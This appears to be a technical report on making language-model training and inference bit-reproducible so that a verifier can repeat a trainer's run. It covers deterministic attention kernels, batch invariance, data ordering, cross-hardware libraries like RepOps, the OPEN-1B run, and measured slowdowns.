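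Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, needs many random draws at each step. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed gives different draws on different manufacturers' chips. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the draws depend on how the program divides the work among threads. They compute each draw directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so draw number 5,000 is the same whichever thread or chip computes it. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that errors average out, also needs reproducible draws. DeepSeek's developers use it on some gradients before sending them between GPUs, so a verifier repeating their training would need the same draws.

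The order of the training data can also depend on the number of GPUs. Many data loaders, the programs that read and arrange the examples, assign different files to different GPUs and build batches from what each one supplies. In *Zephon*, Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, keeping the total batch size the same. With a standard loader, the models' highest and lowest scores on one set of tests differed by 0.92 percentage points. With a loader that supplied identical batches to every set-up, the difference fell to 0.06 points, so most of the original difference came from the data rather than from rounding. A verifier who gets the data order wrong is carrying out a different training run, and a reasonable allowance for rounding should not be wide enough to cover the resulting difference.

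Restarts make this a practical concern. Böther and colleagues cite a projection that a job on 16,000 GPUs would have a hardware failure every 1.8 hours on average, and a job may have to resume on fewer machines. Identical batches then no longer guarantee identical weights, because the gradient sum may be grouped differently. One way to keep the weights bit-identical is to keep the original number of logical workers and have each remaining GPU run several of them. Böther and colleagues credit EasyScale, an earlier system, with preserving the exact model state this way. Otherwise, the trainer must record how many GPUs it used for each segment.

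Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding difference into a much larger one. In these models, a router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that if two scores are nearly equal, a change in the last bit can send the token to a different expert. The router does not itself produce random results. Cankaya ran several of these models on texts of about 120,000 tokens and got identical probabilities each time. In training, however, GPUs that return gradients to the same buffer may compete for places in it, which changes the order of later sums. To avoid this, DeepSeek's developers work out the token order in advance and give each sender its own space in the buffer.

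Reinforcement learning adds another source of mismatch because it usually involves two programs, one that generates answers and one that computes the gradients that make good answers more likely. They hold the same weights but use different kernels and often different layouts, so they assign different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. Training went smoothly without a correction when both programs computed identical bits.

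Entire reinforcement learning runs can also be repeatable. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, two runs with Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. This required a fixed seed for every generated answer, an older attention kernel with a deterministic backward pass, a fixed method of adding gradients between GPUs, and deterministic settings in four other libraries. Identical curves are weaker evidence of repeatability than identical hashes of the final weights. At publication, the generating program was deterministic only with tensor parallelism over one or two GPUs.

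The trainer could save the generated answers and treat them as ordinary training data, so that the verifier could repeat the gradient calculation without regenerating them. But this would not show that the model had written those answers, so the verifier would also have to regenerate a sample of them, using either the recorded batch sizes or batch-invariant kernels.

### Which property a verifier needs

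A verifier with the same type of GPU, the same software and enough machines to copy the trainer's layout needs only run-to-run determinism and complete records. For inference, the records Cankaya lists are the GPU model, the exact weights, the layout, the software versions including any custom kernels, and the batch size at each forward pass. For training, the verifier also needs the order in which GPUs add gradients and any changes in layout after a restart, as well as the usual batches and seed. If an autotuner chose some kernels, the records must include its choices. Most of this information rarely changes, so it needs little storage beyond the checkpoints the trainer already keeps.

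If the verifier has the same chips but fewer of them, it needs layout invariance or a program that imitates the original layout one GPU at a time, as in OPEN-1B. Imitation is slower but puts fewer demands on the trainer, who only has to use a fixed order and record it. Batch invariance matters mainly when the verifier wants to check one answer without recreating the other requests in its batch.

Batch-invariant kernels can put the verifier at a disadvantage by removing a sign of hidden work. Cankaya notes that with ordinary kernels, undeclared examples in a batch can change the bits of the declared examples' results. This sign is unreliable even with ordinary kernels, however. In Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five examples sometimes gave the same result during text generation, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

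Complete records are no longer enough when the verifier uses a different type of chip. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, an earlier account of such experiments, reports that differences between chips hide the smaller effects of batch size and tensor parallelism, while a change of attention algorithm or number format remains visible. A verifier with other chips could therefore detect that a trainer had used a different method, but could not confirm the exact layout from the outputs. To check every bit, it needs arithmetic that gives the same result on both chips, or a way to reproduce the trainer's rounding, such as Cankaya's software emulation of NVIDIA GPUs. Otherwise it has to decide how large a difference to accept.

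## What deterministic kernels cost on a fixed machine

A verifier who uses the same type of GPU and software as the trainer, and has the trainer's records, needs only run-to-run determinism. Most operations in a training step are already deterministic in this sense or can be made so with little overhead. The main exception is the backward pass of attention, where fixing the order of additions can make the kernel take more than 50% longer. A whole training run slows down much less, because this kernel accounts for only part of each step.

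### Why attention's backward pass is the expensive case

In attention, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and uses the resulting scores to mix those tokens' values. The backward pass computes a gradient for every query, key and value.

To compute gradients, FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, divides the keys and values into blocks and gives each block to one of the GPU's processor cores, which works through the queries one group at a time. The gradients of the core's keys and values are sums over queries, so the core can keep those totals in its own registers and add to them in a fixed order. But the gradient of a query is a sum over keys, which are spread across many cores, so each core holds only part of the sum and the parts are combined in the GPU's main memory.

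By default, the cores add their parts by atomic addition. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 makes them add their parts in a fixed order, so core 5 has to wait for cores 0 to 4 even if its part is ready first. *DASH* reports that this reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9% on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China, which means the kernel took up to 1.61 times as long.

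Kernels can avoid the waiting by using more memory or doing more arithmetic. FlashAttention-2 can store each partial sum separately and add them later, which takes more memory and an extra kernel. A common version written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, computes some numbers twice so that no core has to share a sum. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this requires 40% more arithmetic.

Matrix multiplication rarely has this problem in training, because large batches give every core enough independent sums to compute. Suppose a kernel divides its output into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 tiles, too few for a GPU with more than a hundred cores, so splitting each sum between cores (split-K) would save time. A training batch of 16,384 tokens with 4,096 outputs per token has 4,096 tiles. Each core can then compute complete sums, so banning split-K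 slows the multiplication only a little.

Normalization, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, also loses little speed when made deterministic, because one block of threads usually computes the whole sum for a token. Activation functions and bias additions act on each number separately, so there is no summation order to fix. Thinking Machines Lab names FlashAttention's backward pass as the only common operation in language models that becomes significantly slower without atomic additions.

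### Rescheduling the work to shorten the wait

*DASH* treats the waiting as a scheduling problem. Its model has *n* cores, *n* blocks of keys and *n* groups of queries. A core takes *c* units of time to compute its part for one group of queries and *r* units to add that part to the total. A layer has *m* heads, which are separate copies of attention with their own queries, keys and values.

Most language models use a causal mask, which means that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first block of keys therefore contributes to all *n* groups of queries, while the last block contributes only to the last group. Core 0 has *n* tasks per head and the last core has one. Even so, the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 takes about as long as if every core had *n* tasks:

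*T* = *mn*(*c* + *r*) + (*n* − 1)*r*

With 2 heads, 4 cores, *c* = 3 and *r* = 1, this is 2 × 4 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 35 units. The order of the queries causes the delay. Core 3 has a single task, for the last group of queries, but it cannot add its part until core 0 has done so, and core 0 starts with the first group and reaches the last only at the end.

The simplest remedy is to process the queries in reverse, starting with the group that every core needs. Core 3 then finishes its only task early and can take the longest share of the next head. Over two heads, core 0 has four tasks and then one, while core 3 has one and then four. Every core gets five tasks per pair of heads, so for an even number of heads the time is about:

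*T* = *m*(*n* + 1)(*c* + *r*)/2 + (*n* − 1)*r*

In the example this gives 20 + 3 = 23 units. The remaining 3 units are the wait at the start, when all the cores need to add to the same group of queries. A more elaborate schedule removes that wait too by staggering the cores so that no two need the same group at once. It takes 20 units, the minimum for 20 tasks of 4 units each on 4 cores.

In this example, reversing the queries makes the kernel 1.52 times as fast, and with many heads and cores the model's predicted speedup approaches 2 times. The largest speedup *DASH* measured from either schedule was 1.28 times. One reason for the gap is that signals between cores take no time in the model. On an H800 they pass through a shared cache and take from about 200 to over 500 clock cycles, depending on which part of the cache they reach. Without a causal mask, a staggered schedule ran slightly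 slower than the original when it spread a text of 16,384 tokens over 128 blocks.

Register use also limited the staggered causal schedule, which needs about ten more registers per thread. With heads of 128 numbers per token, the extra registers did not fit, so the compiler moved data to slower memory, which made the schedule slower than simple reversal. With heads of 64 numbers, reversal gained little because FlashAttention-3 already filled much of the waiting time with work from other heads.

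Later measurements suggest that the speedup is usually smaller than 1.28×. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) compared several attention kernels on an H100. Judging by the averages, the DASH kernels were about 5% faster than deterministic FlashAttention-3 on a standard grid of test sizes, but about 2% slower on eight sizes taken from real models.

### From a slower kernel to a slower run

If a kernel normally takes a fraction *f* of each training step and a deterministic version takes *s* times as long, the whole step takes 1 + *f*(*s* − 1) times as long. Suppose attention's backward pass takes 15% of the step. In the worst case measured on the H800, *s* is 1.61, so the step takes 1 + 0.15 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09 times as long. A 60-day run would take about five and a half days longer.

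The typical slowdown is smaller. Achanta found that deterministic mode made FlashAttention-3 take 24% longer and FlashAttention-4 take 19% longer. If attention again accounts for 15% of the run time, the whole run slows by 3.6% and 2.9%, respectively. Attention's share grows with text length, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, while the rest of the work per token stays the same.

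*DASH* also timed entire transformer blocks, the repeated layers of a language model, including the forward and backward passes. On three language models with texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, its schedules made a block 2–10% faster. The average was about 5% when image models and a diffusion language model were included, and the developers saw similar gains in their own training on thousands of GPUs. These gains are relative to the older deterministic kernel, so they show that bad scheduling alone had been taking up several percent of the training time, but not how much determinism slows training overall.

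### Adding integers so that no core has to wait

Achanta converted the parts of each query gradient to integers before adding them, which removed the need for a fixed order. Every core can then add its part as soon as it is ready.

The difficulty is choosing a scale that leaves enough precision without letting the total overflow. Before the cores begin, the kernel finds the largest entries in the attention inputs and uses them to calculate a limit *B* on the combined size of all the parts. It then sets the rounding step to a power of two:

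step = 2^(⌈log₂ *B*⌉ − 30)

Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. If *B* is 5, log₂ 5 rounds up to 3 and the step is 2^−27. Each core rounds its part to the nearest whole number of steps and adds that number to a 32-bit total. With 128 parts, each off by at most half a step, the total error from this rounding is at most 64 × 2^−27, or about 0.0000005. All cores calculate *B* from the same maximum values with the same instructions, so they always get the same step.

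To measure how much determinism slows this kernel, Achanta replaced its integer additions with ordinary atomic additions and changed nothing else. The nondeterministic version was only 1.0% faster. The integer kernel was 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic kernel from any library on sizes from real models, and 3% slower on the standard grid.

With the deterministic kernel, a complete training step of a one-billion-parameter Llama model took within 0.5% of the time it took with nondeterministic kernels. Three 2,000-step runs from scratch ended with bit-identical weights, and the loss was in the same range as with other kernels. This is good evidence that attention's backward pass can be made deterministic with almost no slowdown. But Achanta tested a small model on one H100, and the kernel is written for that generation of GPUs and does not yet support latent attention, a variant that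 saves memory. A large run also adds gradients between machines, and this method does not affect that step.

### Determinism in a frontier training run

*DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels at a much larger scale. The bigger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. In its sparse attention, each query uses only selected earlier entries, and many cores have to add to the gradients of the keys and values. The separate buffers described earlier let the cores work without taking turns, but they require more memory and another pass over the data.

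The developers also wanted batch invariance, so that training and text generation would produce the same bits. They therefore replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most cases. Giving up split-K would normally slow down small batches, but they report that further optimization made their kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major scenarios.

Attention during text generation needed a different solution. The simplest batch-invariant method gives each text to one core, which works well if there are enough texts. But with 100 cores and 110 texts, the first round uses every core and the second leaves 90 idle. DeepSeek's developers wrote another kernel for the last, partly filled round. It divides each text among several cores but combines the results in the same order as one core would.

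*DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of the whole set of kernels "minimal" and that of batch-invariant text generation negligible, but gives no percentages. This shows that a leading laboratory found the overhead acceptable, but it is no basis for estimating another trainer's overhead. The laboratory also had its own reasons to accept it. Developers can repeat a deterministic run exactly, which helps them find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss, as well as faulty hardware and software bugs.

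### Having the compiler fix the order

Writing such kernels by hand takes specialist work. Yang and colleagues instead changed the Triton compiler so it can impose a balanced summation tree automatically. Triton normally pairs distant threads first, and the tree depends on how the data is spread across them. The new mode always pairs neighboring numbers first, so the tree stays the same when the layout changes.

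A fixed tree also lets the compiler move numbers to different threads for speed without changing the result. The researchers used this to keep each sum within a single warp where possible, which avoids an exchange through shared memory and two points where threads must wait for one another.

Yang and colleagues compared 27 fixed-order kernels with versions whose order the compiler could choose, tuning both for speed. In 19 cases, the fixed-order kernel was faster than the free-order version or within 10% of its speed. On the H100, six of ten kernels were at least as fast with the fixed order, and one, which adds up columns, was 42% faster. On the newer GB300, one kernel was faster with the fixed order, and the others ran at 57–99% of the free-order speed. A kernel at 57% takes 1.75 times as long, but if it accounts for 2% of a training step, the step is only 1.5% slower. They did not measure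 the effect on complete training jobs.

Their experiments with matrix multiplication show why it is easy to overstate how much a fixed order slows a kernel. For large multiplications, Triton kernels that matched cuBLAS bit for bit ran at 56–93% of its speed. Triton kernels without a fixed order reached only 61–88%, so most of the gap came from using Triton instead of NVIDIA's highly tuned library. Another operation often follows the multiplication. When the researchers combined the two in one kernel, the bit-exact version ran at 95–168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel.

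### The falling price of batch invariance

Batch invariance is harder to achieve in text generation than in ordinary training because the server may process only a few tokens at a time, which is when splitting sums helps most. A verifier needs batch invariance mainly to check single answers, including those a model generates during reinforcement learning.

The table shows how long batch-invariant systems took relative to the same software with its ordinary kernels. Where a source reports throughput, the table gives the inverse of the throughput ratio.

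| Date | System and test | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, first version, 1,000 short answers | 2.1 |
| September 2025 | The same test with a better attention kernel | 1.6 |
| September 2025 | LMSYS, SGLang with its two faster attention kernels | 1.34 on average |
| January 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode, 11 simultaneous requests | 2.2 |
| November 2026 | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, larger models | 1.67–10.3 |
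| November 2026 | Detent, same models and loads | 1.04–1.17 |

The rows use different models, loads and GPUs, so they do not form a clean trend. The January figure comes from *LLM-42* by Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who ran 11 requests at once. Only one needed a deterministic answer, but SGLang switched the whole batch to the slower kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

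They also tested individual kernels. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix kernel from Thinking Machines Lab peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS, a loss of 63%. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a loss of about 20% in its own test. Unlike cuBLAS, the kernel did not use several features of NVIDIA's newer GPUs, so much of the measured loss came from a lack of optimization.

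The last two rows give the best evidence that much of the overhead comes from engineering. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) compared two ways of getting batch invariance on the same H100s, using Llama 3.1 70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The built-in deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues observed that many faster kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change only because the software chooses a different kernel or setting when the batch changes.

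Detent analyzes the program that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values that must be fixed so that the batch doesn't affect the choice. For Llama 3.1 70B, it had to fix three values for attention and three for adding results between GPUs. It then searches for roughly 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest settings for the expected traffic. In typical use, it was 2.4 to 5.7 times as fast as the built-in modes, with about the same accuracy on math problems as SGLang's mode. The built-in modes had their largest slowdowns on overloaded servers where requests kept piling up, but they still took at least twice as long as Detent in two further tests without growing queues.

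The overhead stays low only if the operator can predict the traffic. When Xin and colleagues tuned the settings for Qwen3 on short chats and then gave the model long documents, one test took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. Changing the settings can change the bits of the output, so an operator who retunes the server would have to record when.

Other researchers avoid batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues generate text with ordinary kernels, then check groups of tokens in batches of a fixed size and roll back whenever a token differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed sizes so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. It reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

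For reinforcement learning, Xin and colleagues measured complete training steps as well as text generation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 100 steps, using the same kernels to generate answers and to compute gradients. The generation and training programs produced bit-for-bit identical token probabilities. Generation took 1.03 times as long per token as with ordinary kernels, and the time for the whole step stayed within 4% of the time with ordinary kernels. In another experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole step took 1.18 times as long per token, and most of the extra time went into training rather than generation.

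### What the deterministic modes of frameworks guarantee

Most trainers would rather turn on a setting than write kernels. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces nondeterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where it can't. Yang and colleagues say the mode guarantees determinism only within a single PyTorch release on a single platform. The mode also stops the autotuner from trying different configurations for reduction kernels, so a model may run slower even where its original kernels were already repeatable.

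The slowdown from deterministic kernels depends on which faster kernels they replace, so it varies between models. In 2021, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that determinism increased training time by up to 746% on one type of GPU. They tested mainly image-recognition networks on hardware and software that are now several generations old, so the figure is of historical interest only.

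Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, also has a deterministic mode, but the repeatable reinforcement learning runs that LMSYS describes required more than turning it on. Among other changes, the engineers had to forbid nondeterministic algorithms in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library and give cuBLAS a fixed amount of working memory. They used FlashAttention-2, an older attention kernel that is slower than FlashAttention-3 on H100-class GPUs, but LMSYS does not report how much training slowed overall.

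These settings may not affect every library. On the GH200, PyTorch's deterministic mode did not disable a nondeterministic cuDNN attention kernel. A trainer who wants to promise repeatable results should therefore run a segment twice and compare the hashes before starting the full run.

Libraries for CPUs have similar conditions. Intel's oneMKL returns bitwise identical results only if the program, the instruction set and the number of threads stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instruction set fixed can cut the library's speed by more than half.

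## What identical results across different hardware cost

A trainer and a verifier with different kinds of chip can get the same bits if both follow the same rules for every addition, rounding and random draw. This slows training far more than making results repeatable on one type of machine does. The software that Donaghy and colleagues used to train OPEN-1B was 5 to 12 times slower than ordinary software on the same GPUs, depending on the number format and the size of the cluster. In ordinary number formats, most of the slowdown comes from avoiding tensor cores, whose floating-point sums differ between chips.

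### One order and one convention everywhere

*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a Microsoft software library built on two rules. First, a basic operation such as a division or an exponential must return the correctly rounded result, which is the floating-point number nearest to the exact answer, so every chip that follows this rule returns the same bits. Second, any calculation made of several basic operations must perform them in the same order on every chip.

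PyTorch's deterministic mode enforces neither rule across devices. The project page for Microsoft's *RepDL* lists matrix multiplication, division by 10 and square roots as operations that can still give different results on different chips in that mode.

Even a formula can leave the order of operations open. Batch normalization, which rescales numbers inside a network, subtracts a mean μ from each number *x*, divides by a measure of spread *s* and multiplies by a weight *w*. A program can compute ((*x* − μ)/*s*) × *w*, or it can compute *w*/*s* first and multiply that by *x* − μ. The two are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. Xie and colleagues give each version its own function name, so the programmer's choice of function determines the rounding.

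Some algorithms return the same sum regardless of the order of the additions, but Xie and colleagues consider them too slow for deep learning and fix the order instead.

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, follows the same approach and covers NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. Where these chips differ in capability, its developers, Donaghy and colleagues, match the least capable one. Apple's GPUs replace subnormals, the tiny numbers below a format's normal range, with zero, so RepOps makes CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs do the same, although both could keep them.

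In other cases the chips can follow either of two conventions, so the developers only have to choose one. When a program divides a list of numbers by 6, a CPU performs a correctly rounded division, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a stored value of 1/6. The results can differ in the last bit, so OPEN-1B multiplies by the stored value on every device.

Another such choice is whether to allow the fused multiply-add, which rounds once where separate multiply and add instructions round twice. RepDL allows it. Donaghy and colleagues write that RepOps forbids it, but *Internals*, a page of Gensyn's documentation, describes sums that use it. Either convention gives matching results if everyone follows it, but a verifier would have to know which one the trainer's version of the library used.

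Random numbers also need a common rule, so RepOps computes each draw from the seed and the draw's position. OPEN-1B used no dropout, so it needed random numbers mainly for its starting weights.

These conventions can change when the developers improve the library. Gensyn also sells software that runs trained models and issues a receipt, a set of hashes that lets others check the output. Gensyn warns that version 0.6.0 of this software changed the bits that one normalization kernel returns, so some receipts from version 0.5.0 may no longer pass a check with the current release. A verifier who may need to re-run training years later would have to keep the old software working.

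### Parallel outputs, sequential sums

Matrix multiplication shows how a library can fix the order and still use thousands of cores. To multiply a matrix *A* by a matrix *B*, a program runs three nested loops. The outer two go through the rows and columns of the output. The innermost loop computes a single output number by adding *K* products:

*C*[*i*][*j*] = *A*[*i*][1] × *B*[1][*j*] + *A*[*i*][2] × *B*[2][*j*] + … + *A*[*i*][*K*] × *B*[*K*][*j*]

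Only the innermost loop adds numbers, so only its order affects rounding. Arun and colleagues let the GPU compute the outputs in parallel and in any order, but make it add the products for each output strictly from first to last.

Training usually involves enough separate sums to keep every core busy. In Xie and colleagues' example, some layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, compute 802,816 sums for a single image, while an A100 has 6,912 ordinary cores. For cases with too few sums, RepDL offers a separately named version that adds numbers in pairs.

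The library can still adapt to each GPU in ways that don't affect the sums. According to Gensyn, the library's kernels set the height and width of a tile to suit the GPU's memory, but divide the sum into pieces of the same size on every GPU.

Trainers normally use tensor cores for this work, but software cannot change how each chip's tensor cores group and round products. Xie and colleagues therefore support only FP32 and say lower precisions are harder because matrix units follow no common standard. Ordinary cores follow IEEE 754, so they can give matching results, but they are much slower.

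### The first measurements, in FP32

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch on single NVIDIA GPUs, using FP32 throughout. For matrices larger than 1,024 by 1,024, they report that the reproducible version took about 30–60% longer. Their detailed results partly exceed that range, with about 35% on a T4 (an older, cheaper data-center GPU) and 60–70% on an RTX 3090 (a consumer card). With matrices of size 256, where there is less work to spread over the cores, it took around 200% longer.

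They also timed complete models. An overhead of 100% in this table means that the reproducible version took twice as long.

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
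| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The ordered sums account for only part of the slowdown. On the T4, large matrix multiplications took only 35% longer, but training the Llama model took 374% longer. Arun and colleagues attribute the difference to the T4's smaller and slower memory. DistilBERT slowed down badly even on an A100, partly because it is small and partly because it uses several operations the developers had not tried to optimize.

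A large training run needs 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and more than one GPU, and these tests used neither.

### OPEN-1B: a run that one machine can repeat

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and a program for repeating steps on other hardware. Engineering problems forced them to restart the run six times from earlier checkpoints, and they used the repeated steps to check that the hashes still matched.

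The data order does not depend on the cluster. A random number generator seeded with the run's seed picks the source of each document, such as web pages or computer code. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software joins the chosen documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.

The software divides the windows among GPUs only after that. With *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when *m* is divided by *R*. Window 20 goes to GPU 20 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but its contents and its place in the training order stay the same. To resume after a crash, the software needs only a small record of its place in each source, the state of the first generator and any tokens left over from the last cut.

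The gradient sums need a fixed order as well. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, adds gradients in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on one device, the result agreed with NCCL's to about one part in 10^11, but the bits differed. They replaced the step that adds gradients within a machine. In their version, each GPU first sends the others the pieces they will add, which involves no arithmetic, and then adds the pieces it has received, in order from GPU 0 to GPU 7.

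In the main part of the run, a step used 288 small batches, six for each of the 48 GPUs. An auditor's single device repeats such a step as follows:

1. It runs GPU 0's six small batches, multiplies each gradient by 1/6 and adds them up.
2. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total for the machine, and multiplies that total by 1/8.
3. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
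4. It multiplies the sum by 1/6, updates the weights and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The device combines two totals as soon as both are ready, then combines the result with that of the next pair, so it does not have to keep all six totals until the end. With eight machines, it would hold at most four full-size gradients instead of eight, and it can move those that are waiting to disk.

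One H100 processed about 5,300 tokens per second during the speed tests. At that rate, repeating a step of 4.7 million tokens would take about 15 minutes, and repeating the entire run would take about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, a volunteer must first repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. Repeating all hundred steps from one checkpoint to the next would take an H100 about 25 hours.

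### What the run cost

Donaghy and colleagues also trained the same model for short periods with ordinary PyTorch in BF16 and with a BF16 version of RepOps. The table gives tokens per second, with model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in brackets. MFU is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training work. They calculated it from a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second per GPU in all three cases and left out the overhead of hashing.

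| Machines, with 8 H100s each | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, int8 | PyTorch speed ÷ int8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 (40.5%) | 23,600 (3.3%) | 42,100 (5.9%) | 6.8 |
| 2 | 534,000 (37.5%) | 46,800 (3.3%) | 82,700 (5.8%) | 6.5 |
| 4 | 923,000 (32.4%) | 91,800 (3.2%) | 159,700 (5.6%) | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 (26.6%) | 129,100 (3.0%) | 217,500 (5.1%) | 5.2 |

The gap narrows on more machines because PyTorch gets less efficient, not because RepOps improves. The machines exchanged gradients over a slow network. If six machines were exactly six times as fast as one, a PyTorch step would have taken about 2.7 seconds. It took about 4.2, so about a third of the time went to overheads that a single machine does not have. The int8 version also lost about 3 seconds per step this way, but that was a smaller share of its almost 22-second steps. On a faster network, PyTorch would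 lose less time and the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8.

Fixing the order of the sums between machines added some of those 3 seconds. NCCL normally passes pieces of the gradient around a ring, so the time hardly grows with the number of machines. In the ordered version, machines exchange their entire gradients in pairs, then form new pairs and exchange again. Two machines need one exchange and four need two. Because six is not a power of two, the software has to split six machines into groups of four and two, combine the groups and send the result back.

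For an 804 MB buffer, the ordered sum took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two machines, 1.59 times as long on four, and 3.54 times as long on six, where it took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.8. Eight machines would need only three exchanges. Each exchange took roughly 0.6 seconds on two and four machines, so at that pace eight machines could finish in about 1.8 seconds, faster than six machines did.

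Hashing took about 6 seconds per step regardless of the number of machines. That was 4.9% of the step time on one machine and 21.4% on six, because the rest of the step took less time on six. With hashing included, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, and ordinary PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast. At PyTorch's speed, the 27.8-day training run would have taken about four days.

Hashing is the easiest overhead to reduce. The software copied the model's state from the GPUs to the CPUs before hashing it, and Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPUs would remove nearly all of the delay. A trainer could also hash only every hundredth step, which would cut the average delay to 0.06 seconds per step, but auditors would then have to repeat a hundred steps before they could compare anything.

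### The price of using integers

Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit integers (int8) because integer sums come out the same in any order. This let them use tensor cores after all. In most layers, the software converts the weights and inputs to integers, multiplies them and converts the result back.

Gradients are harder to convert because a few very large values force a coarse scale on all the others. The software first applies a fixed rotation that spreads the large values across the rest. This reduced the error in the weight gradients from about 5% to about 1%.

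The integers also caused two failures. In an earlier attempt, the attention kernel returned zero gradients for all queries, and the overall gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. In another, the network learned its integer scales during training, following an existing method, and the scales drifted until rounding errors overwhelmed the weights in some layers. Recalculating the scales from the weights at every step fixed this and took about 2% of the step time.

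The finished model was worse than it would have been in BF16. A comparison run in PyTorch, with the same design and the same data in the same order, ended with a training loss about 0.2 lower. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so OPEN-1B gave the correct token about 18% less probability, as a geometric average. This gap is large, since OPEN-1B's own loss on text outside the training data fell by 0.2 while the amount of training data grew eightfold, from 50 billion to 400 billion tokens.

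The loss gap comes from 8-bit training, not from fixed summation orders, which change only the last bits. A trainer could avoid it by using RepOps in BF16, but training would then be 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine instead of 6.8 times. OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a standard set of tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. However, OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the effect of the arithmetic.

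### Why the two sets of measurements differ

Reproducibility made training a Llama model 1.67 times slower in Arun and colleagues' test on an A100, and made training OPEN-1B 12.2 times slower in another group's test in BF16. Both tests used the same library and models of similar size, and they differ mainly in what each group compared the library with.

Arun and colleagues used FP32 for both versions. They do not say whether PyTorch used tensor cores, but it almost certainly did not. A T4's tensor cores cannot take FP32 numbers, and PyTorch 2.4, which they used, does not run FP32 matrix multiplications on tensor cores by default. Their figures therefore show the overhead of a fixed order when both versions run on ordinary cores.

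The OPEN-1B comparison was with BF16 on tensor cores, the normal setup for training. NVIDIA rates an H100 at about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second on its tensor cores and about 67 trillion FP32 operations per second on its ordinary cores, a ratio of almost 15. RepOps in BF16 achieved about 33 trillion, half the rated speed of the ordinary cores, while PyTorch achieved about 40% of the rated speed of the tensor cores. By this measure, the reproducible kernels used the ordinary cores well, and nearly all of the 12-fold gap came from not using tensor cores.

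Donaghy and colleagues do not state which cores their BF16 kernels used, so this explanation is an inference, but the numbers fit it well. Judging by the numbers, the kernels also seem to use fused multiply-add, as described in Gensyn's documentation. Without fusion, the ordinary cores could do at most about 33 trillion operations per second, and real programs rarely reach a chip's theoretical limit.

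The OPEN-1B figures are the relevant ones for a trainer deciding whether to adopt such a library. The 67% overhead applies only to those who already train in FP32 on ordinary cores, which hardly anyone does for large language models.

### How much of the gap engineering could close

In BF16, better programming could make RepOps at most about twice as fast, because it already reaches half the speed of the ordinary cores. The rest of the gap will remain as long as the tensor cores on different chips add floating-point products differently. Xie and colleagues hope manufacturers will agree on a standard, which would remove the obstacle for future chips but not for those already in data centers.

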